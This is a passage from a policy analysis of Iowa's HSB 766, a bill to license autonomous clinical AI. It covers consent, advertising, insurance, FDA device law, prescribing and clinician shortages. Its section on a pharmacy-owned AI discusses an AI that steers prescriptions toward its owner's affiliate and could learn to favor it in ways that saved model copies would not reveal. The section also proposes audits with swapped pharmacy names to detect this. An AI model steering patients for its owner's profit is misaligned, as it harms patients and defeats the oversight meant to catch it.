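A patient with high blood pressure who can't get an appointment for four months would still read in the L3 notice that they could see a human clinician "at any time". In practice, they would have to choose between the AI and going without care until the appointment.

This patient's consent would still have some value, because people can validly agree to treatment when the alternative is much worse, as patients with appendicitis do when they agree to surgery. But patients need to understand what they are accepting. The L3 notice leaves out how often the AI makes serious mistakes and whether waiting four months would be more dangerous, which are the facts this patient most needs. The board could probably have required companies to add their test results, since it could write rules on public protection.

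Under the "right to try" clause, such a patient's informed consent and a physician's signature would also have overridden the board's limits on the company. The bill therefore relied most on consent from the patients with the fewest alternatives.

### How far patients trust AI care

Most Americans want the kind of information the notices would have provided. In a Pew Research Center survey, 72 percent of US adults said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about using AI in their care (Kikuchi 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). In addition, 53 percent felt they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI, and 63 percent wanted more say.

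Many patients would also dislike what the L3 notice told them. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that in a later Pew survey, 60 percent said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes a more favorable result, but patients' comfort depended on human oversight, which L3 would have reduced.

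In a QuestionPro survey about something close to L3, 42 percent of Americans were comfortable with AI prescribing medication without a physician, while 40 percent were very uncomfortable. Yet *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about one in four are comfortable with doctors using AI, which should be less worrying than AI prescribing without a doctor. Differences in wording and sampling probably explain the mismatch, so none of these figures is a good forecast of how many Iowans would have accepted L3 care.

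People's behavior doesn't always match their stated views. In a national poll for Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), 42 percent of adults were open to AI in their care, down from 52 percent in 2024, but 51 percent had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a medical professional. In a poll by the health policy organization KFF (2026), 69 percent of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it to provide reliable health information, compared with 18 percent of those who hadn't. Good experiences may build trust, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to try it.

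### Loyalty and advertising

Giving patients the required notices would not stop a company from recommending whatever earned it the most money, so the bill also placed L2 and L3 companies under a duty of loyalty to act "solely in the best clinical interest of the patient". A company would have broken this duty if it set up its AI to favor an option that benefited the company financially over a similar one that offered the patient better value, coordination or efficiency. It could still have favored the option that benefited it if the two were equally good for the patient.

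The bill also banned ads and sponsored results from any consultation, diagnosis or treatment plan. As worded, the ban applied to the interface of any "clinical AI service", a term that included chatbots that needed no license, so a free chatbot that showed an antacid ad beside its answer about a user's chest pain might have broken the rule. The Cicero Institute's January text bans ads only by licensed companies. An Iowa court might have read the bill the same way, because the section's heading refers only to licensed companies.

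A related provision banned prompts that push patients to request a particular drug or an optional service "for the sole purpose of financial gain". The word "sole" would have made the ban hard to enforce, because a company promoting its own $30 vitamin plan could have argued that it also hoped to improve patients' diets. Version 2.0 of the model act drops the ban.

The bill did less to stop companies from profiting from patients' data. It required them to follow HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, only to the extent that HIPAA already applied. HIPAA may not cover a company that takes cash and never bills an insurer electronically. The Cicero Institute's version 2.0 improves on this by treating every licensed company as a health care provider under state privacy law.

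### An AI owned by a pharmacy chain

Suppose a pharmacy chain owns an L3 company whose AI writes 1,000 prescriptions and recommends the chain for 700 of them. The regional average for the chain is 30 percent, and a gap of 40 percentage points across 1,000 prescriptions is far too large to be chance. The board could have audited this pattern but would not have had to. If it found that the AI recommended an affiliate at a rate "significantly higher" than the regional average, the law would have presumed unlawful steering.

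The company could then have tried to rebut the presumption by using its saved copies of the AI to show that the recommendations were based on objective data. Allowing a rebuttal is fair because there may be an innocent explanation. For example, many patients may have found the AI through the chain's own app and already used its pharmacies.

Suppose the company reviews the 700 prescriptions and finds two kinds of case:

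- In 450, the chain had the lowest price or could supply the drug soonest.
- In 250, its only advantage was that the AI's app was linked to the chain's pharmacies, so the patient could pay and arrange pickup without leaving the app.

Under the bill, a good reason for a recommendation could be price, speed or "enhanced convenience through vertical integration", meaning the convenience of one company owning both the AI and the pharmacy. That convenience would have justified the 250 of the company's recommendations that price and speed did not, which would have defeated the presumption entirely.

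The convenience may be real, and patients are more likely to take a drug they can collect easily. But the owner can create that convenience by linking the app only to its own pharmacies, so almost any company that owns a pharmacy could have met the test. The bill also doesn't explain how to weigh convenience against price. If a drug cost $12 at the chain and $4 at an independent pharmacy, the company could have cited convenience under the steering rule, while the board could have cited "superior value" under the duty of loyalty.

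The company could have overcome the second argument by disclosing that it had the same owner as the chain and showing at least two unaffiliated pharmacies just as prominently, where these were reasonably available. This would have satisfied the duty of loyalty, even without showing the pharmacies' prices. Version 2.0 requires only the disclosure, so a patient might see just one pharmacy's name.

Under version 2.0, the saved copies can leave out another firm's closed model, so they might not show that the AI had learned to favor the chain. A better audit would run the same cases through the whole system with the pharmacies' names swapped, to see whether the AI still favored the chain. A better rule would require the AI to ask which pharmacy the patient wants and show prices before recommending one, so that convenience would count only when the patient chose it.

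### Which insurers would have had to pay

The insurance commissioner's rules would have recognized L2 and L3 companies as providers. If a state-regulated insurer would have covered a medically necessary service from a human, it could not have refused to cover the same service "solely" because an AI provider delivered it.

Under this rule, an insurer could still have refused a claim because the service wasn't medically necessary or the company was outside its network. The bill also didn't require equal payment, so an insurer that paid a clinician $80 for a visit could have offered an AI provider $10. The Cicero Institute's first memo calls the rule "Mandated Private Coverage", whereas version 2.0 states that it is not a coverage mandate. The two descriptions can be reconciled, since the rule would have limited an insurer's power to reject a type of provider without adding any new benefit to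 a policy.

The rule would not have applied to many employer plans. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a 1974 federal law, generally overrides state laws that deal with employee benefit plans. States can still regulate insurance, but they can't treat a self-funded plan, in which the employer pays workers' medical claims itself, as an insurance company. State insurance rules therefore don't apply to these plans, which cover most Americans with employer insurance.

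Patients often can't tell which kind of plan they have. The rule could have helped a worker whose small firm buys an insurance policy but not a neighbor at a large manufacturer that funds its own plan, even if both carried cards from the same insurer. The bill also couldn't have made Medicare, the federal program for people 65 and older, pay for AI care.

Under Iowa's bill, an insurer that covered a type of therapy from a human could not have refused to cover it solely because an L3 company provided it. By contrast, a bill that Colorado legislators considered in 2026 would prohibit insurers from covering psychotherapy conducted by AI, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1139* (2026).

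### Medicaid and the state budget

HSB 766 told the state's health department and insurance division to work with the board on billing codes, pilot programs or coverage decisions, but it didn't require Medicaid to cover AI care. Until the federal government confirmed it would share the cost, Iowa would have had to pay for any covered services with state or other nonfederal money. This rule, which the Cicero Institute calls a "federal firewall", would have protected Iowa from having to repay federal money claimed in error.

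The firewall makes AI care look more expensive to the state than it is. Federal money normally covers more than half of Iowa's Medicaid spending, but under the firewall the state pays the full cost of AI visits. Suppose the federal share is 60 percent, a clinic visit costs $80 and an AI visit costs $20. The state pays $32 for the clinic visit and $20 for the AI visit. It saves $12 each time AI replaces a clinic visit, but loses $20 each time a patient uses AI for a problem they would otherwise have ignored, or sees a clinician afterward anyway. The state breaks even if 62.5 percent of AI visits replace a clinic visit. If federal money also covered 60 percent of the cost of AI visits, 25 percent would be enough.

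KFF's poll gives some reason to doubt that so many would. Of people who used AI for physical health advice, 58 percent followed up with a doctor or other provider. But the chatbots they used generally couldn't prescribe, so an L3 service might have replaced more visits. Some extra visits would also be worth paying for, such as one that caught an untreated infection.

The Iowa Legislature's staff do not appear to have published a fiscal note, an official estimate of a bill's cost, for HSB 766. They did write one for the House-passed version of *HF 2676*, another 2026 medical licensing bill. The lack of a note for HSB 766 is unsurprising because the bill never left committee, but it meant that legislators had no official estimate of what Medicaid coverage might cost.

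The January model act suggests $500,000 to start the board, but Iowa's bill included no money for this and relied on fees set high enough to cover the board's costs. If the board had cost $500,000 a year and licensed five companies, each would have owed an average of $100,000 a year, which a large company could afford but a start-up might not.

### Paying for patients instead of visits

An AI can hold thousands of conversations at once, so a company paid for each visit would have a strong reason to encourage unnecessary visits. The bill tried to prevent this by making two other payment methods the default. Under capitation, a company receives a fixed amount for each patient over a set period. Under value-based care, its payment depends partly on results or total cost. A company could have charged by the visit only if the payer and the board agreed in writing that these methods were impractical.

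At $10 per patient per month, a company with 10,000 patients would receive $100,000 whether the AI spoke to each of them once or 50 times. The company would have no financial reason to add visits, but it would have one to provide too little care. If it also had to pay for blood tests, it would save $30 each time its AI skipped a $30 test. Linking part of the payment to patients' blood pressure would help, although the company might then try to avoid patients whose blood pressure is hard to control.

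A monthly payment suits a long-term condition like high blood pressure better than a single bladder infection, so the board would probably have allowed payment per visit for many short illnesses. The Cicero Institute predicts that value-based payment and competition will lower costs for the state and private insurers. They might, but its memo gives no estimate of the savings.

### Would coverage help people who can't pay cash?

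The Cicero Institute argues that without insurance payments, companies will sell AI care for cash and exclude vulnerable people. Cost affects who turns to AI. In a poll by West Health and Gallup, 32 percent of respondents earning less than $24,000 a year said they had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2 percent of those earning $180,000 or more.

These figures support the case for cheaper care, but they also show that people who can't afford a doctor already use AI. A chatbot generally can't give them a prescription or a blood test. Where AI can prescribe, the cash price may already be low. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal in Utah, which is less than many insured patients' copayment for an office visit. Insurance would matter more for AI services that cost more to provide, and for the tests and drugs the AI orders.

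Coverage would also not have helped people without insurance. Medicaid patients had the most to gain, since they can struggle to pay even a few dollars, but the bill left the state to decide whether Medicaid would pay for AI care.

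## Whether a state license is enough under federal law

A license under HSB 766 would have let an AI provider treat patients under Iowa law, but it would not have exempted the company from federal law. The FDA would probably regard most AI that treats patients by itself as a medical device, so a company without FDA clearance could have held an Iowa license and still broken federal law.

The Cicero Institute reaches a more favorable answer, using an argument with three steps:

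1. States regulate the practice of medicine.
2. A company whose AI treats a patient is practicing medicine, not selling a device.
3. A state can therefore license that company without waiting for the FDA to clear its AI.

States regulate medical practice, but federal law still governs the tools practitioners use. A surgeon needs a state license to implant a pacemaker, for example, and the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to sell it. The argument that a state license is enough for an AI works only if calling the AI a practitioner stops it from also being a product.

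### The three license classes

Each Iowa license would have had a class as well as a level from L0 to L3. The bill bases the classes mainly on what makes the AI lawful to use.

| Class | What it covered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Clinical services that rely on the state's authority over medical practice, not on FDA clearance or approval | A company's own AI that diagnoses infections and prescribes antibiotics |
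| B | Software that the FDA has cleared, authorized or approved | Eye screening for people with diabetes |
| C | Therapy, coaching or monitoring that doesn't involve making a diagnosis | A chatbot that provides therapy to someone with depression |

Class B raises the fewest legal problems. A company with FDA clearance for the exact use in its application would automatically have been eligible. But if the FDA had cleared a program to help radiologists, running it without a radiologist would be a different use that would normally need a new FDA decision. The board could have added its own conditions only where federal law allowed. Federal law generally bars states from setting device safety requirements that differ from or add to the FDA's, so a company might have challenged some of Iowa's benchmarks.

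Class C is less secure under federal law. Under the bill, providing therapy through AI is the practice of medicine and "distinct from the commercial sale of a medical device", but the FDA already treats some therapy software as a device. In 2024 it cleared Rejoyn, a smartphone app for symptoms of depression. The FDA generally leaves low-risk wellness products alone, such as a coach that encourages healthy people to exercise. Class C would have covered both therapy software and wellness coaches. It would also have allowed AI to treat a "patient-identified condition", so someone who believed they were depressed could have started therapy without a clinician confirming it.

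Class A was the most ambitious of the three because it would have covered new AI that the FDA had never reviewed. The bill compares these services to laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself. The January model act also includes a formal legislative finding that such tests are professional services that states regulate, but Iowa's drafters left that finding out.

### Medical practice can still involve a regulated product

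In 2014 a federal appeals court rejected a similar argument from a Colorado stem-cell company. Its physicians took cells from patients, had a laboratory grow them, and injected them back to treat joint and bone problems. The company said this was medical practice, which the FDA had no power to regulate. The court held that the cell mixture was a drug, so the FDA could regulate it even though licensed physicians were using it on their own patients.

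The same reasoning would probably apply to AI. Even if Iowa called a company a health care provider, the FDA could still treat its software as a device. Federal law protects a clinician's freedom to use a legally marketed device for a purpose that isn't on its label. That helps a physician who finds a new use for a cleared program, but not a company whose program needed clearance and never got it.

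### The laboratory-test ruling

Supporters of Class A have a better precedent in a ruling on laboratory-developed tests. The FDA had mostly left these tests alone for decades. In May 2024 it issued a rule to regulate them as medical devices, which it estimated would cost laboratories more than $1 billion a year. Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court for eastern Texas struck down the rule on March 31, 2025.

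According to Papagiannopoulos in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, one of the two main grounds for the decision was the legal definition of a device, which lists physical things such as instruments, machines and implants. The judge held that a laboratory test is a service that uses such things. When a radiologist reads an x-ray, for example, the x-ray machine is a device but the reading is not.

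The other ground was that Congress had created a separate federal system for laboratories and strengthened it in 1988. The judge reasoned that the 1988 law would have made little sense if the FDA could already regulate laboratories' tests as devices. The government didn't appeal, and the FDA formally withdrew the rule in September 2025.

Papagiannopoulos thinks companies could use this reasoning in disputes over clinical software and AI. Bradley, Deschauer and Ballingrud also expect challenges over other services that the FDA regulates as devices (*District Court Strikes Down FDA's LDT Rule, Opens the Door for Challenges*, 2025). An article in The National Law Review argues that the ruling implies software can't be a device at all, because it isn't a physical object.

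That last reading is hard to defend because in 2016 Congress excluded certain kinds of software from the definition of a device. If no software could be a device, Congress would have had nothing to exclude. The judge reasoned similarly against the FDA when he asked what purpose the 1988 laboratory law would have served.

A more modest argument is that an AI provider sells a service and only uses software to deliver it, as a radiologist uses an x-ray machine. But the x-ray machine is still a device, so on this analogy the software would be one too. The comparison is also weakest for L3, because removing the software leaves nobody to diagnose the patient, whereas a trained radiologist can still interpret images without the machine.

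Laboratory tests differ from autonomous AI in other ways that mattered to the ruling:

- Trained professionals develop and perform the tests, and a patient's physician orders them. An L3 company's AI would deal with the patient directly.
- The federal laboratory system requires inspections and regular proficiency tests. No similar federal system covers AI that the FDA doesn't regulate.
- The judge defined the tests as the work of a single laboratory and didn't explain what would happen if two organizations developed one together. Many AI providers would build on another firm's model.

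The ruling also came from one district judge. It canceled the FDA's rule nationwide, but courts in Iowa wouldn't have to follow its reasoning in a case about AI.

The analogy isn't entirely reassuring for patients either. The laboratory system checks whether a laboratory performs its tests competently, but not whether a result reliably indicates disease, a gap the FDA wanted to close. For an AI that diagnoses infections, that reliability would be the most important thing to check, and under Class A, Iowa's board would have been responsible for checking it.

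### Which software the FDA regulates

Software intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is generally a device, but the 2016 law exempts some that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on January 29, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or sensors.
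- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that advises patients directly fails the third condition, and the guidance states that such software meets the definition of a device. Software that makes a diagnosis from a photograph fails the first condition, so an AI that identifies rashes from photos would be a device even if a dermatologist checked every answer.

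Iowa probably couldn't have solved this by making the company itself a health care professional, because the FDA uses that term for an individual with a license, registration or certification, not a company. The FDA's guidance isn't legally binding, so a company could ask a court for a broader definition. But the company would also have to meet the fourth condition, which at L3 would mean arguing that the AI can independently review its own recommendations.

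The guidance gives many examples, and small differences can change the result:

| What the software does | The FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Gives a clinician a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | Not a device, if it meets the other conditions |
| Suggests one antibiotic to a clinician, based on symptoms and recent history | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is appropriate |
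| Predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Recommends a treatment to a patient | Device |

The 24-hour prediction is a device because a clinician who has to act quickly is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. The same worry about rushed review arises with L2 supervisors.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the FDA changed its policy in an earlier version of the guidance, published on January 6. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation, since many existing policies remain. Both descriptions are fair. The FDA became more lenient toward tools for clinicians,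 including those that give a single recommendation, but that does little for a company whose AI treats patients without a clinician.

Software that is a device doesn't always need FDA review before release. The FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software, including some that patients use. A chatbot's maker can also say that it doesn't intend the product for diagnosis or treatment, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Health. An L3 applicant could hardly say that, because it would have had to tell Iowa's board which conditions its AI was meant to diagnose or treat. The application would have been good evidence for the FDA that the software was a device.

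### Who may prescribe

Federal drug law creates a separate problem because it allows a pharmacist to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". Dispensing without a valid prescription violates that law, so the pharmacist would be at risk as well as the AI company.

The federal drug statute doesn't define "practitioner", and in practice states decide who qualifies. When states allowed nurse practitioners to prescribe, Congress didn't have to name them in the statute. An AI provider could argue that its Iowa license gave it the same status. The opposing argument is that a practitioner has always meant a person with clinical training, and that Congress wasn't thinking of software companies when it wrote the statute.

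HSB 766 did little to help the company's side. It let L2 and L3 companies issue "medication orders" for prescription drugs but used the word "practitioner" only for humans. One more sentence would have made Iowa's intention clear, although a federal court could still have disagreed.

A cautious pharmacy chain might have refused to fill these prescriptions until a court settled the question. The bill protected pharmacists from punishment by Iowa's pharmacy board for relying on a licensed AI provider, but it couldn't protect them from federal prosecution. At L2, the supervising clinician could have avoided the problem by signing each prescription, though this would have removed much of the AI's independence.

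In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238) to change the federal law. According to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), the bill would let AI qualify as a practitioner if the state had authorized it to prescribe and the FDA had approved it. House leaders sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee. A 2023 version never got out of committee, and the current one will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

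Stephan Fihn, a physician at the University of Washington, told MedPage Today that the proposal seemed premature. It doesn't specify which drugs AI could prescribe and in what settings, or whether a physician would have to review the prescriptions. States and the FDA could settle those details, so the bill is less permissive than it first appears.

H.R. 238 would have helped a Class B company at L3, which would already have had both state and federal permission. It would not have helped Class A companies and might have hurt them. If Congress allowed AI to prescribe with FDA approval, a court could reasonably conclude that AI without that approval may not prescribe. H.R. 238 would also make the technology the prescriber, whereas Iowa would have licensed the company.

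HSB 766 avoided another difficulty by excluding controlled substances, such as opioids and most stimulants for attention deficit disorder. Prescribing those drugs requires federal registration as well as state permission. Antibiotics and blood-pressure pills don't require the federal registration, but they still need a valid prescription.

### What Class A would have permitted

A state can't override federal law, so HSB 766 did not authorize anything that federal law expressly prohibited or that would put a company "in conflict with" the federal laws on devices and controlled drugs. The Cicero Institute's January text is a little looser and withholds authority only where the conflict is "unavoidable". Iowa's version would have made it harder for a company to claim that its license covered an AI that lacked required FDA clearance.

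That leaves surprisingly little for Class A to do. Here is how the FDA would probably treat Class A software at each level:

| Level | Would the FDA probably consider it a device? |
|---|---|
| L0 | Often not, if the software only informs or advises clinicians |
| L1 | Yes, because it replaces clinical judgment in urgent cases |
| L2 | Usually, unless a clinician reviews each recommendation before it takes effect and the software meets the other conditions |
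| L3 | Yes, because no clinician reviews the recommendation |

Class A would therefore have been safest at L0, where a company didn't need a license. The AI systems that most needed a state license would usually have needed FDA permission too.

If a company with a Class A license at L3 had treated 5,000 Iowans for infections without FDA clearance, the FDA could have sent a warning letter or asked a federal court to shut the service down. The company might have argued that laws on interstate commerce did not apply because it operated only in Iowa. But courts presume a link to interstate commerce in cases about devices, and the company would have had trouble disproving that link if its AI ran on servers in another state.

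In a malpractice case, a patient could also have argued that the chapter never authorized an uncleared device, so the medical director's protection from liability didn't apply.

The FDA might have done nothing. Many states licensed cannabis shops while federal law banned the drug, and the shops stayed open because federal authorities mostly chose not to prosecute. An AI company could have operated the same way. But the Cicero Institute promised investors legal certainty, and a business that depends on federal officials not enforcing the law doesn't have that, because a new administration could change the policy in a few months.

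A company could still have used Class A to collect evidence for FDA clearance, then moved to Class B once it had clearance. But federal rules also cover tests of uncleared devices on patients, and a study that poses a significant risk normally needs the FDA's permission before it starts. The bill expressly left those rules in place.

A simpler bill would have limited L2 and L3 to AI that had FDA authorization or a written statement from the agency that it didn't need authorization. This would have given up the faster route to market that the Cicero Institute wanted, but it would have made it much clearer to companies, pharmacists and patients which services were legal.

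### Federal policy in late 2026

Congress has not passed a general law overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order also called for legislation to override many of them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the department has to persuade a court that the law is invalid.

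HSB 766 would have been an unusual target for a challenge under federal law, since its main purpose was to let AI companies into a market. Some of its requirements, such as the L1 license for chatbots that now need no state license, could still have attracted one. If Congress had overridden every state law written specifically for AI, it could also have hurt the companies the bill was meant to help. They might have lost the AI license while remaining subject to Iowa's ordinary ban on practicing medicine without a license.

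Federal agencies have been developing their own routes for clinical AI. In December 2025 the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot for digital devices that treat certain chronic conditions, including high blood pressure, as part of a Medicare payment experiment. The FDA can agree not to enforce some requirements, including review before sale, while the maker collects patient data. Such an agreement would give a company whose AI adjusts blood-pressure medicine more legal protection than a Class A license, because the FDA enforces the federal law.

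ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, announced the ADVOCATE program in early 2026. It aims to produce FDA-authorized AI agents that can manage heart disease, and a second AI to monitor them. The agents would provide a service close to the one L3 was meant to allow, but their developers have to satisfy the FDA.

Some developers would prefer a single national license over separate approval in every state. A company that wanted to treat patients nationwide under laws like Iowa's might need 50 licenses, and even if states readily accepted each other's licenses, it would face 50 sets of rules on reporting, insurance and supervision. The federal board that Bressman and colleagues propose would avoid much of this duplication. In creating the board, Congress could also settle whether the AI is a device and whether it may prescribe, which no state can do.

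A regulator's mistake could harm more patients under a national license than under a state one. If Iowa had set its benchmark for kidney infections too low, the harm would have stayed mostly in Iowa unless other states accepted its licenses. A federal board that made the same error would put patients in every state at risk, so it would have good reason to start with a few conditions and limit the number of patients.

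## Whether autonomous AI would relieve Iowa's shortage of clinicians

The main argument for HSB 766 was that AI could treat Iowans who can't see a clinician soon enough. Iowa is short of specialists and of rural clinicians, and AI could probably take over some routine primary care. But by a rough estimate, AI whose decisions a physician checks (L2) could provide about four-fifths of the benefit of fully autonomous AI (L3), so the shortage is a much better argument for L2 than for L3.

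The argument has four steps:

1. Many Iowans can't see a clinician in time.
2. AI could safely handle part of what they need.
3. A license would bring AI services to them.
4. Delay is itself a harm.

The summary of the Cicero Institute's January model act, the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), repeats the claim that human clinicians alone can't solve the problem and argues that "delaying solutions is a choice to maintain these harms".

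### How short of clinicians Iowa is

People who describe the shortage often cite Iowa's rank of 44th among the states, which appears in the Association of American Medical Colleges' figures for 2020. Iowa had 223.6 active physicians per 100,000 people across all specialties, compared with 272.0 in the median state, according to the AAMC's *Iowa Physician Workforce Profile* (2021). It ranked 35th in primary care alone. Business Record reports that the Cicero Institute has put Iowa 45th in primary care, but the institute may have confused this with the AAMC's rank for all physicians who treat patients, which was 45th.

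Newer figures show the same pattern. The first row below comes from *The US has 304 physicians per capita* (Becker's Physician Leadership), which uses AAMC data, and the others come from *Iowa Rural Primary Care Workforce* (University of Washington, 2026).

| Clinicians per 100,000 people | Iowa | US |
|---|---|---|
| All active physicians, 2024 | 239 | 304 |
| Primary care physicians, 2025 | 110.1 | 108.1 |
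| Nurse practitioners, 2025 | 103.7 | 107.5 |
| Physician assistants, 2025 | 49.9 | 56.2 |

So Iowa has about a fifth fewer physicians per resident than the country as a whole, but about as many in primary care. Its worst gaps are in specialties. It has the fewest obstetrician-gynecologists per resident of any state, according to Barton (2025), in *Can Iowa turn the corner on its doctor shortage?*

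Primary care is also spread unevenly. Rural Iowa has 77.5 primary care physicians per 100,000 people, compared with 135.6 in urban Iowa. With nurse practitioners and physician assistants included, rural Iowa has 197 clinicians per 100,000, the same as the rural United States.

These figures come from a federal registry that doesn't show how much each person works. It lists 2,271 family physicians in Iowa, whereas the American Academy of Family Physicians counts 1,580. The University of Iowa Office of Statewide Clinical Education Programs (2026) counts about 1,100, leaving out administrators and physicians who work only in hospitals. Patients therefore have fewer family physicians available than the registry lists, though the same is probably true in other states.

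HSB 766 would have lifted the board's limits for consenting patients in federal shortage areas if a physician signed off. According to Iowa HHS (2024), the state's health department, a shortage designation can apply to a place, a group of people or a single facility. For a place, the usual test in primary care is at least 3,500 residents per full-time physician, or no more than about 29 physicians per 100,000 residents. By the University of Washington's figures, only four of Iowa's 99 counties (Adair, Louisa, Taylor and Worth) have so few. Accounting for part-time work would add counties to the list, and federal shortage areas can also cover part of a county or just its low-income residents.

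Worth County has no primary care physician and only a couple of nurse practitioners. But it borders Cerro Gordo County, which has 153 family physicians per 100,000 people, the highest rate of any county in Iowa. Someone in Worth County may therefore live a short drive from a clinic despite the shortage within the county.

### Whether patients can get an appointment

Distance isn't the main obstacle to primary care, at least for people on Medicaid. The *Managed Care Network Geographic Access Reports* (2026) from Iowa Total Care, one of the state's Medicaid plans, show that every adult member lives within 30 minutes or 30 miles of a primary care provider, and that the average distance is 2 miles. These figures don't show how soon a provider has an opening.

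Good data on waiting times are hard to find. Iowa's five Medicaid plans, two of which are dental plans, are supposed to survey how long members wait for appointments, but four either didn't do so or did it incompletely, according to Iowa HHS's *Calendar Year 2025 External Quality Review Technical Report* (2026). In the same review, about 86 percent of adult Medicaid members responded favorably about getting the care they needed, and about 86 percent about getting it quickly. Both results were significantly better than the national average.

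Iowa also ranked first among the states in a West Health-Gallup survey of residents' experience of health care, but it earned only a C+. In the top ten states, about one person in five reported not getting recommended treatment (North Iowa Now's *Iowans Give State Health Care a C+, Still Best in the Nation* (2025)).

Physicians describe a worse situation. Josh Rehmann, a family physician and clinical leader at the UnityPoint hospital system, told Barton that every county has an opening for a primary care provider. Alison Lynch, president of the Iowa Medical Society, said patients who can't find timely primary care increasingly go to emergency rooms, which are also short of staff. These accounts and the surveys can both be right, since a state can do better than most and still leave many people waiting. The first step in the supporters' argument is sound, but nobody has shown how many Iowans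 it applies to.

### What AI could do from a distance

AI could remotely renew prescriptions, treat some minor illnesses and follow up with patients who have stable chronic conditions. Someone with high blood pressure can measure it at home and report the results. If the AI prescribes a drug or orders a blood test, most patients can get it locally. Iowa Total Care's members live an average of 2.4 miles from a pharmacy and 5.3 miles from a laboratory or x-ray service. The studies of AI interviews and treatment plans leave it uncertain whether AI can do this work safely without supervision.

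Much of the care Iowa lacks requires hands-on work and equipment. In 2024, 62 of the state's 77 rural counties had no practicing obstetrician-gynecologist, according to the Common Sense Institute (2024), a think tank. An AI could answer a pregnant patient's questions, but it could not deliver the baby, set a broken bone, do a biopsy or staff the emergency rooms that Barton describes as competing for physicians.

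Mark Burkard, who directs the University of Iowa's cancer center, says that people who had to travel up to three hours for care tended to be underdiagnosed, get treated late and fare worse as a result (AMA's *A statewide push to deliver top cancer care to rural Iowans*). An AI might detect warning signs of cancer sooner, but patients would still need scans, surgery and chemotherapy.

The best example of autonomous AI filling a rural gap comes from Iowa. In testimony to Congress, Mansoor (2024) credited the state with developing autonomous AI that screens people with diabetes for eye disease, even in the smallest rural communities. About 10 percent of Iowa's adults have a diabetes diagnosis, and few small towns have an eye specialist. But this AI needs a camera and clinic staff, and it came into use without a state license.

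### A rough estimate of the visits

If each of the AAFP's 1,580 family physicians sees 60 patients a week for 46 weeks a year, they handle about 4.4 million visits a year. For every 100 visits, the table lists an assumed number for each purpose and a guess at how many of those an AI could replace.

| Purpose | Visits | AI could replace (low) | AI could replace (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor illness | 20 | 5 | 12 |
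| Follow-up of chronic disease | 35 | 7 | 18 |
| Everything else, including examinations, procedures and unclear symptoms | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 12 | 30 |

On these assumptions, AI could handle 520,000 to 1.3 million visits a year, the work of 190 to 470 family physicians. Some patients would still see a clinician afterward. If 58 percent did, as in KFF's poll of people who used AI for health advice, AI would free the time of only about 80 to 200 physicians. That percentage might be lower for an AI that can prescribe than for the chatbots in the poll.

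Iowa Public Radio's *Iowa's troubling physician shortage is expected to get worse* (2024) reports a projected shortfall of about 1,600 doctors by 2030. That total includes doctors outside primary care, so AI could help without coming close to closing the gap.

The estimate leaves out nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who also see many of these patients. It doesn't count people who now get no care. It also leaves out most prescription renewals, because clinics usually handle them between visits. Automating renewals would save staff time but free few appointments.

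If a physician spent three minutes checking each AI decision, most of the gain would not depend on L3. Making 520,000 to 1.3 million checks would take the full-time work of about 14 to 36 physicians, less than a fifth of the 80 to 200 whose time the AI would free. Those reviewers could work from anywhere in the state, so a rural town would not have to recruit them. L3 would matter more if a proper check took ten minutes, because checking would then use more than half of the time saved.

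### Whether it would reach the people who need it

An AI company that served Des Moines could serve the rest of Iowa at little extra cost, without having to persuade anyone to move to a place like Taylor County. That is an advantage over every plan that depends on recruiting. But the bill did not require the company to adapt its service for patients who struggle with technology.

Older patients may have trouble using autonomous AI services. AMIE's patients in the Boston trial were younger than the clinic's usual patients. An 80-year-old with five prescriptions and a weak internet connection may find an online sign-up like Doctronic's harder than calling the clinic. An AI that worked over an ordinary phone line, or from a tablet at the local pharmacy, would avoid much of this difficulty.

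Rural Iowans use remote care when someone sets it up well. The University of Iowa (2025) describes a program that equips small-town hospitals for virtual visits, including one that a farmer joined by phone from a tractor. The story is promotional and covers one patient, so it doesn't show how many others could do the same. Rehmann told Barton that virtual care helps but can't make up for retirements.

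Iowa's legislature let HSB 766 lapse and also made remote care slightly less profitable. Its 2026 health budget cuts $491,000 from state Medicaid spending by changing what the program pays for telehealth, according to the Iowa Hospital Association's *2026 Legislative Summary* (2026). Restoring that money would be a cheap way to support a service that already reaches rural patients.

### Other remedies

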